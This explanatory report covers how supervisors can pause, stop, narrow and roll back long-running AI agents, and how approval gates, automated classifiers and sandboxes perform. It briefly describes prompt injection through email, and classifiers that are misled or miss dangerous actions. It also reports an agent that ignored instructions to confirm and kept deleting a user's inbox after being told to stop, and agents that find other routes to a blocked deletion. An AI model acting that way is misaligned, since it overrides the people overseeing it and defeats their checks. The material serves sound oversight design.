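# Human intervention points for long-running AI agents: what supervisors can pause, reprioritise, narrow, stop and undo

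## What is a long-running agent, and where can a person step in?

An AI agent is an AI model connected by software to tools, such as a mailbox, a file system or a bank's payment interface, which it calls repeatedly to carry out a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs to check in with a person. A run is one execution of the task, from its start or trigger to its end. The supervisor is the person with the authority and means to intervene in a run.

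People use "long-running" loosely. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes long-horizon reasoning, a model's ability to plan and execute many steps that depend on one another, from long-running execution, in which the agent's process keeps running for hours or days. Supervision depends mostly on execution time, since even an agent doing simple tasks can complete many of them overnight. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, deciding across many sessions how and when to act. Always-on agents are now ordinary products. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists Microsoft's Autopilot for companies, and personal assistants such as Claude Duet and OpenAI Dots, which start at $20 and $100 a month.

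In this invented but ordinary example, a wholesaler has an agent that processes its supplier invoices every night. A scheduler starts the run at 10 p.m. The agent reads the incoming mail and starts two other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work. The matching sub-agent compares each invoice with its purchase order, and the correspondence sub-agent writes to suppliers about any mismatch. The main agent edits the ledger and issues payment orders, which the bank settles in one batch at 5 a.m. The supervisor, who is the head of accounts payable, goes to bed at 11 p.m. and reads the agent's summary at 8 a.m.

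### The loop, and the openings in it

The model inside an agent produces only text. It cannot move money or open a file. The harness, which is the software around the model, does that, and the two take turns:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and the record of the work so far.
2. The model writes back either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its details: pay this supplier, this amount, to this account.
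3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules and then executes it, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. The tool does its work and returns a result, such as the bank's reference number or an error message.
5. The harness adds the result to the record and returns to step 1.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes much the same loop for its programming agent, which plans, edits code, runs the tests, observes the results, repairs failures, updates the notes and repeats.

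Each turn of this loop has two good points for a person to step in, both documented by AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents. The harness can halt after the model has chosen a tool call but before the call runs, and the person then sees the tool's name and parameters. It can also halt after the tool has finished but before the model's next turn, and the person then sees the result. In the wholesaler's case, the person would see a payment order at the first point and a bank reference at the second.

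At the earlier halt, AgentScope lets the person say yes, say no, or supply a tool result themselves. For example, a supervisor could answer a proposed payment with "not paid, goods in dispute" and let the run continue from there. The commands for both halts contain the word "stop", which is misleading because the run can resume afterwards.

The tool runs between the two moments. A person can still kill the process then, but may not know afterwards whether the bank received the order. A safe interrupt boundary is a point at which no side effect (a change outside the agent's own memory) is half done or of unknown status.

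A supervisor can also step in outside the loop, before and after a run. Before a run, the supervisor chooses the task, the tools and the limits, and can ask to see a plan. Anthropic lists four parts of an agent as possible points of oversight: the model, the instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can reach. Its example is an agent that files travel expenses. An instruction might tell the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars, whereas without tools the model could read a receipt but not submit it. Withholding a tool limits the agent even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. After the run, the supervisor can read the results, undo some of them, and cancel the next night's run before ten o'clock.

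### Four classes of action

How much a late intervention can achieve depends on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. The classification borrows from database theory, where engineers have long paired each step of a lengthy transaction with another that compensates for it.

- **No change.** The action leaves the outside world as it was: reading a file, querying a database.
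- **Exactly reversible.** A second action restores the earlier state completely. Deleting a file that the agent has just created is one example.
- **Compensable.** No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. A correction can follow a mistaken email, and a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible.** Nothing makes up for the action, or only at a prohibitive cost. Zhai and colleagues give a settled financial transaction and the deletion of data that has no backup.

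They call the first class "idempotent", a term programmers normally use for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Marking an invoice "paid" is idempotent in that sense but still changes the ledger, so "no change" is the safer label.

The wholesaler's agent performs actions of all four kinds:

| Action of the invoice agent | Class | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, invoices and purchase orders | No change | None needed |
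| Start a sub-agent | No change in itself | Depends on what the sub-agent then does |
| Compare an invoice with its order (matching sub-agent) | No change | None needed |
| Edit a ledger entry | Exactly reversible | Write the old value back |
| Write to a supplier (correspondence sub-agent) | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Issue a payment order, before five in the morning | Exactly reversible | Withdraw it from the batch |
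| The same order, once the bank has settled it | Irreversible | None that the company controls |

As the last two rows show, an action's class can change while the supervisor sleeps. The payment commits at five in the morning, after which the payment tool cannot withdraw it. The ledger edit can be undone only if someone kept the old value, and correcting it will not fix a report that a colleague has already built on the wrong figure. Even an "irreversible" overpayment can sometimes be recovered, because an honest supplier, unlike a fraudster, will usually return it or set it against the next invoice.

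The classes leave out the size of the damage, so mistaken payments of 30 euros and 300,000 euros are in the same row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that combines size and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A supervisor deciding which actions to guard needs to know both how large the damage could be and how reversible it is.

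An action that changes nothing itself, such as reading an email, can still be risky. Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The invoice agent reads mail from outsiders all night, and a message like this could lead it to order a payment.

### What each intervention keeps

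Five interventions recur in agent software under various names. They differ in what survives them.

| Intervention | What the supervisor does | What survives | What the supervisor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the run with its state saved | The agent's record and its place in the task | Time |
| Stop | Ends the run for good | Finished work and side effects, good and bad | The chance to continue this run |
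| Reprioritise | Changes the order or goals of the work as the run continues | The record and any work that still fits | Work that the new goals make useless |
| Narrow | Takes away some tools, data, money or time | The run and its goal | Whatever needed the missing tool or budget |
| Roll back | Returns the agent, its files or outside systems to an earlier state | Everything from before that state | Later work, including the sound part |

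Suppose the head of accounts payable discovers at one in the morning that the agent has been treating Swedish kronor as euros. Forty payment orders are already in the batch, which the bank will settle at five. Pausing or stopping the agent prevents new orders but doesn't keep the bank from settling those forty. Reprioritising could move the Swedish invoices to the end of the queue, which gains some time. Removing the payment tool prevents new orders while letting the agent continue matching. These four interventions only affect what the agent does next, so the supervisor needs a rollback to get the forty orders back.

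Rollback covers two parts of an agent's state, which Zhai and colleagues distinguish as what it has in its context (its instructions, observations and reasoning) and what it has changed in the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world. Rolling back the context alone can be worse than rolling back neither. If someone returns the agent's context to midnight but leaves later payment orders in place, the agent has no trace of having issued them and may issue them again.

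Descriptions differ on whether reprioritising preserves work. Zhai and colleagues write that users of current agents must either wait for a possibly wrong result or interrupt and lose all progress. OpenAI, in its guide to Codex, advertises mid-run course corrections that do not lose progress. Zhai and colleagues' claim looks too broad for current products, though a correction that preserves the agent's progress does not undo an email it has already sent.

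### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A person can oversee the same run in three ways, which differ in practice by what happens when the person does nothing. With an approval gate, the run waits until someone accepts or rejects the proposed action. With monitoring, the supervisor watches and the run continues unless they interrupt it. With review, the supervisor looks at results after the agent has produced them.

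A person can approve single actions or a whole plan. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. For tasks with dozens of actions, Anthropic also offers a mode in which the user edits and approves the plan before the agent starts, and can still step in later.

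An approval step can be automated. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have by default used an automated check on tool calls on most non-enterprise subscription plans. The check allows safe calls and blocks risky ones. When a call is blocked, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval. Every action in a run may therefore pass an approval step without a person approving any of them.

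Monitoring and review are easy to confuse because both rely on the same log. Kiplinger describes agents that send an alert when they need approval and keep a running record of each step. A head of accounts payable who reads that record at half past ten in the evening is monitoring, but by eight the next morning the payments have settled and reading it is review. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic has proposed that AI companies separately report how much agent activity they monitor, how long it takes before review, and how often they flag an agent's behaviour. A company could monitor a lot of agent activity but be slow to review it.

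### Why duration matters

A longer run puts more actions between human checks. If the invoice agent makes one tool call a minute, it makes 600 between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and a currency error at 10:15 p.m. can affect every later foreign invoice. Side effects can also build on one another. If a supplier replies to a mistaken email and the agent acts on the reply, there are several linked actions to undo by morning. Overnight work is often the selling point, so the supervisor may be asleep. Fortune (2026) quotes an enthusiastic user, Diamandis, whose agent does eight hours of work overnight: it reads a thousand pages, organises files, drafts project plans and books travel. Most of that is harmless or easy to reverse, but the travel booking is compensable, usually for a fee.

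Figures on how long agents work alone date quickly. In early 2026 Anthropic found that the time Claude Code worked before stopping, among its longest-running sessions, had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) reports that by November one developer could leave a set of Claude agents working for 14.6 hours. The agents built eleven features for a phone app, one after another. A manager agent, rather than a person, approved each plan and merged each finished feature. The model was active for only 26% of the time, so elapsed time overstates how much an agent does. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a research system at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that coordinated thousands of agents and ran continuously for a week. Both the 14.6-hour and week-long runs are showpieces,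 so we can't infer from them what a typical run is like.

Total working time is better evidence of typical use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured use of Codex and found that the median OpenAI employee had it working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day, roughly equivalent to three agents working around the clock, because the measure adds together the hours of agents running at the same time. It does not show how long any single run lasted. Usage outside OpenAI was much lower. The measure also excludes non-interactive work such as batch scripts, so it would probably miss an invoice agent that runs on a nightly schedule.

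At some AI companies, agents now work more hours than people do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. It also reports that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. At Anthropic, the ratio of agent hours to human hours had reached six to one by August, according to Inc. Russia's report on the company's study of its own staff. Even a non-technical employee there would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. The study also found that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human to answer, which partly explains why companies want fewer approval gates.

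Engineers knew this arrangement long before language models. Thomas Sheridan of MIT described supervisory control as people intermittently programming a computer that controls a process and continually receiving information from that computer. Later research on pilots and plant operators found that people whose job is reduced to monitoring lose track of the process and perform worse when they have to take over. The head of accounts payable, who gets one summary at eight in the morning, has less information than Sheridan's operators did.

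## What can be decided before the agent acts?

The head of accounts payable is awake for only the first hour of the invoice agent's run, so they have to set most of their controls over the night's payments by 11 p.m. They can approve or change the agent's plan, write standing rules, confine the agent to part of the company's systems, cap its time and spending, and make it ask before taking certain actions. Some of these controls work with nobody watching, but others depend on a person reading what the agent proposes, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that people often don't.

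### Approving the plan

The agent draws up a plan for approval by reading the relevant files and listing the steps it intends to take. The wholesaler's agent might plan to match tonight's invoices to their purchase orders, convert foreign amounts to euros, ask the supplier about any mismatch and order payment for the rest.

Users reject plans far more often than single actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (requests to run a command or edit a file) but reject 39% of plans.

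A plan may well be the better place to intervene. The agent presents it once, in ordinary language, and little work is lost if the person rejects it. It also shows the agent's approach, which is where developers most often see problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. The developers also gave their agents less autonomy in planning than in any of the other ten activities in the survey, with 34% allowing high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

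If a user refuses a deletion command, the agent may look for another way to delete the same files, because it can't tell whether the user objected to the command or to the deletion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one command and rejecting the whole approach.

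Still, the gap between the two rejection rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most single commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which never gets tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject a whole plan when they only want one step changed, and people who ask for a plan probably intend to discuss it. The 39% rejection rate for plans is good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they judge them well, because Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users accepted.

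An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. The wholesaler's plan correctly includes currency conversion, but the agent then reads kronor as euros. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they expected. Over an eight-hour run, the agent will also meet situations that the plan doesn't cover, so it helps to require a check-in before any departure from the plan. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 59% of the developers who had stepped in over unrequested changes wanted such a check-in, compared with 34% of the rest.

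### Standing rules

Supervisors can set standing rules for how an agent handles a type of action. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips ordinary permission prompts. An organisation can also set a connected tool to "ask". According to Anthropic's documentation, calls to that tool then need approval even when a user's own rule allows them.

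Allow rules often permit more than the people who write them realise. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also had broad rules. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch Codex with its restrictions off. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows only a project's test command.

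Rules can also fail because people avoid making decisions when they write them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven that overreached. The third group first wrote rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, and then decided whatever the rules left open.

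The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action individually and 54% for the group with automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when those questions came up during the day, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 actions without needing anyone's attention. The comparison between groups is weakened because Yan added people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, the difference from automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no one's real money or messages were at stake. These weaknesses matter less for the finding that people mostly chose "ask". Choosing "ask" only postpones the supervisor's decision, often to a busier moment.

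### Sandboxes, budgets and conditions for asking

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without reaching anything outside. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands there, without network access. It needs approval for anything else. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and so needed no approval.

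The drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that network access breaks the isolation. The invoice agent is a hard case because its riskiest job is sending orders to a bank, and no sandbox can contain the effects of those orders. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. If the only copy of the ledger is in a folder the agent may edit, the agent can ruin it without asking.

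Limits on time and money don't require anyone to judge a particular action. The harness can cap the number of steps, the duration of each command or the amount of text the model processes, and a payment tool can cap the amount paid. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents and, in one set-up, allowed them at most 60 steps per task. For the wholesaler, a cap based on a normal night's payments might be the best defence against the currency error. Reading kronor as euros makes a Swedish invoice roughly ten times too large, so a few such payments would reach the cap. Wrong payments that stay below the cap would still go through.

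When the agent reaches a limit, the harness can end the run or ask the supervisor whether to continue. In a survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63% of those who had intervened because of time or cost wanted a check-in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Among all respondents, 65% wanted the agent to ask before it touched code that matters for security or that a live system depends on, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

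Some of these conditions can be enforced more firmly than others. Software can check whether a payment exceeds 10,000 euros, but the model itself usually has to judge whether an instruction is ambiguous, and it may miss the ambiguity. A condition that exists only as an instruction to the model can fail completely. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

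### What people do with approval prompts

An approval gate on each action is less cautious than it looks, because it relies on a person staying attentive through dozens or hundreds of prompts. People stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate, a few months before the 97% figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user is trying to get their own work done while also judging the accuracy, safety and possible consequences of the agent's steps.

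Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

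Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey can't establish causation. But it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

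User approval is an imperfect safeguard, partly because the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is in that script.

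Adding more gates could therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending only some. The study had no human participants, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of a single permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

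The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

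The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did harm, so a developer with a live database at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The decline from 17% to 5% may partly reflect selection, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. I would not treat 13.6% as an estimate of how often real users catch a dangerous command. Still, a gap this wide is hard to attribute entirely to the test setting, and it fits what developers report about themselves.

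By Anthropic's counts, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding human review after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to only 89.6%, although a reviewer who saw far fewer prompts might do better.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

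### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode replaces the person at the gate with a classifier, a second AI model whose only job is to allow or block a proposed action. It has since become the built-in starting mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's deny rules and explicit ask rules. As Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains, these still block or prompt before the classifier is involved.
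2. The harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that match a narrow allow rule. It sets aside broad rules of the Python kind.
3. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them later.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of sub-agents. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
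5. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
6. An allowed action runs. For a blocked one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block.
7. At the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approval, or ends the process if the agent is running without an interface through which to ask anyone.

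The last step matters for overnight work because an invoice agent that runs unattended in this way would stop at its third consecutive block and leave the remaining invoices for the morning.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier, and it keeps hostile instructions in an email or web page from reaching it. The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

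Codex's automated reviewer checks actions at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI describes it as a separate agent that receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look things up without changing anything. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the harness interrupts the agent's turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

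### What automated reviewers miss

How often auto mode misses a dangerous action depends heavily on the test. The highest figure below comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately used tasks with a clear aim but an unclear scope or level of risk.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
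| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier (Anthropic) | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment (Anthropic) | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of Anthropic's figures, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate on these cases from 6.6% to 17%, but cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

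Ji and colleagues found a different gap, which is that the classifier never checks edits to project files. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 changes that agents made in their test, and agents often turned to them when the expected command wasn't available. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that it did check. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the kind of task was different. Their test dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes.

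Like a human reviewer, a classifier has to judge a command without seeing its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a program. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" means, so the same command can delete old build files in one project and source code in another. They built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, one harmful and one harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. They used another company's model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the figure doesn't measure the product as sold.

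The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs a command in a sandbox, gives a reviewing model a short list of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. Used inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, it reduced the damage to 6.9%. The list also reduced false alarms. In the researchers' own set-up, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the list and 1% with it. The method works only for actions that a sandbox can contain, so it can't be used for bank transfers.

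OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. It never checks what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, but that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

### What is left for the person

Even with an automated reviewer, the supervisor decides what the agent is for, which systems it may treat as trusted, and which actions no one may approve. The supervisor also approves the plan, chooses which actions should still need human approval, and answers when the harness falls back to asking a person. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Wu, Chen and colleagues also advise human review where the stakes are high.

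One reason for this is the size of the possible loss, since a miss rate of 11% may be tolerable for scratch files but not for large payments. Another is that the classifier typically misjudges what the user agreed to, which the user knows best. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Cutting the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough to make people review them carefully, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. What the prompt shows probably matters too. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed files were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the recipient or amount, and they refused 60% of unrequested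 actions when they decided every action themselves. Yan's tasks differ too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison, but plain descriptions take little effort to provide.

For the wholesaler, a workable gate might cover only payments above 10,000 euros and first payments to a new bank account. The request would show the supplier, the account number, and the amount in the invoice's currency next to the amount in euros. Seeing both amounts gives a supervisor a fair chance of spotting the kronor error. If no one answers before the bank settles the batch at five, the payment waits until the next night, because a late payment usually costs the company less than a wrong one.

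## When can a run be paused or stopped without leaving work half done?

The invoice agent may have to halt overnight because a payment needs approval or because the head of accounts payable has spotted an error. Whether it leaves work half done depends on what it was doing when it halted.

### Where the safe boundaries lie

A run can halt safely before a tool call starts or after its result comes back, but halting in between is risky. Each side effect of a call has a commit point, which *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines as the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as when it has handed an email off for delivery.

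| Moment in a payment order | Can the run halt here? |
|---|---|
| The model has written the order, but the harness has not sent it | Yes, no order exists |
| The harness has sent the order, but the bank has not answered | No, the bank may or may not have it |
| The bank has returned a reference number | Yes, and someone can still withdraw the order before five |
| The connection broke before the answer arrived | Not until someone has checked with the bank |

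Broken connections are a common cause of double payments. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a client whose connection drops partway through an exchange can't determine whether the request succeeded or whether to retry it. An agent that treats a connection error as a failed payment may pay twice.

Careful record-keeping doesn't solve this completely. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that if the harness records a payment before making it, a crash in between may leave a record of a payment that never happened, while a crash after paying but before recording leaves the payment unrecorded. The harness can't do both in one all-or-nothing transaction, because the outside service can't take part in it. The slides recommend checking the service after a restart and doing only what is missing, instead of replaying the plan. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*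 (Joshi, 2026) lists logging side effects before they run as a rule to test in every harness. This order is better for payments, because nobody has a reason to check for a payment that was never recorded.

A halt between two tool calls can still leave the business task half done. If the agent marks an invoice "paid" with one call and halts before issuing the payment order with the next, both calls are in a known state but the ledger is wrong. The agent avoids this error if it issues the payment order first and marks the invoice only after it has the bank's reference. Khan describes a similar problem with card payments, which often reserve the money first and take it later. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the later charge, the money stays reserved.

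### Yielding and killing

In cooperative pausing, the supervisor's command sets a flag that the agent's program checks between steps, so the agent finishes its current step before pausing. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* describes a cancel command that works this way in Locus, the company's agent toolkit. The loop saves its state and exits at the next safe point, so someone can resume the conversation later. HUMΛN's *Controlling execution lifecycle*, a vendor's page, gives an invented example close to the wholesaler's. A reviewer notices wrong totals partway through a batch of invoices and presses pause. The agent finishes extracting data from the current invoices and pauses, then the reviewer corrects the source file and resumes the run.

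The drawback of pausing after the current step is delay. If that step is one tool call that writes to 300 suppliers, the agent will write to all of them before it pauses. An agent whose program never checks the flag won't pause at all.

Killing the process is faster, but it doesn't recall an order that the bank already has, and other programs that the agent started may keep running. Joshi describes a case in which the harness discards a model reply but the command requested in that reply keeps running, under an identifier the model never saw. One of Joshi's rules forbids starting any new tool call or model request after a stop. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed the test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which suggests that stopping is hard to implement correctly even for a developer who has written down the requirements.

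For most work it makes sense to ask the agent to yield first, kill the process if it hasn't yielded after a minute or so, and then treat the status of every unanswered tool call as unknown. But if the agent is doing damage, such as deleting the wrong folder, the supervisor should kill it immediately, because stopping partway limits the loss.

### Waiting for hours or days

If a payment order needs approval at 2 a.m. and the supervisor wakes at seven, keeping a program running for five hours just to wait is wasteful and fragile. Many toolkits therefore save the run and shut it down:

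1. At a safe boundary, the harness saves the record of the work and the action awaiting approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that stores the tool's name and all its parameters, so that the action a person approves is exactly the one that runs later.
2. Only after saving does the harness announce the pause. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which is designed for long scientific projects, saves the conversation and a copy of the workspace before any wait of unknown length.
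3. The process exits and frees the computer. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, a different process or machine can resume the run later if it has the checkpoint's identifier and access to the same storage.
4. The run waits. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit made by the company LangChain, waits indefinitely.
5. When the answer arrives, the harness loads the saved state and the agent checks whether the world has changed. LangChain's documentation tells developers to re-read things like prices, stock and policies after a long pause. At the wholesaler, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have sent a credit note.
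6. The harness passes the answer to the waiting step, and the run continues.

Steps 1 and 5 can conflict. The stored parameters guarantee that the agent pays the approved amount, but a credit note may have made that amount wrong. In that case, the agent should make a new request instead of editing the approved one. LangChain recommends this for workflows in which a separate system handles approvals.

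How much work the saved state preserves depends on when the harness saves it. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph can save before the next step starts, save while the next step is running, or skip saving intermediate state. The last setting is the fastest, but a crash partway through the run loses the work.

Pausing one payment need not hold up the rest of the night's work. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can continue with other tasks. LangGraph can't pause only part of a run, according to a reply in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a thread on LangChain's forum. The reply recommends a separate run, with its own saved state, for each task, which for the wholesaler would mean one run per invoice. The reply also warns against letting two simultaneous runs share one saved state, because they can overwrite each other's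 work.

### Why a resumed step may run again

When a step asks for approval, LangGraph pauses the run by raising an exception, a signal that makes the running code abandon what it was doing. On resume, LangGraph starts that step again from its first line, so any code before the request runs a second time. When the code reaches the request again, it receives the person's answer instead of pausing. If the invoice agent's step emails a supplier and then asks for approval to pay, the supplier gets two emails.

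Re-running the step is deliberate. Code stopped partway through a step has temporary values and open connections, which are hard to store for a week or move to another machine, whereas the data passed between steps is easy to save. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, on LangChain's forum, a developer called Anthony complained about duplicated log entries and having to split steps in two. The reply was that re-running is "the contract". It recommended either moving work that must happen once into an earlier step or writing a marker into the saved state so that the second pass skips it.

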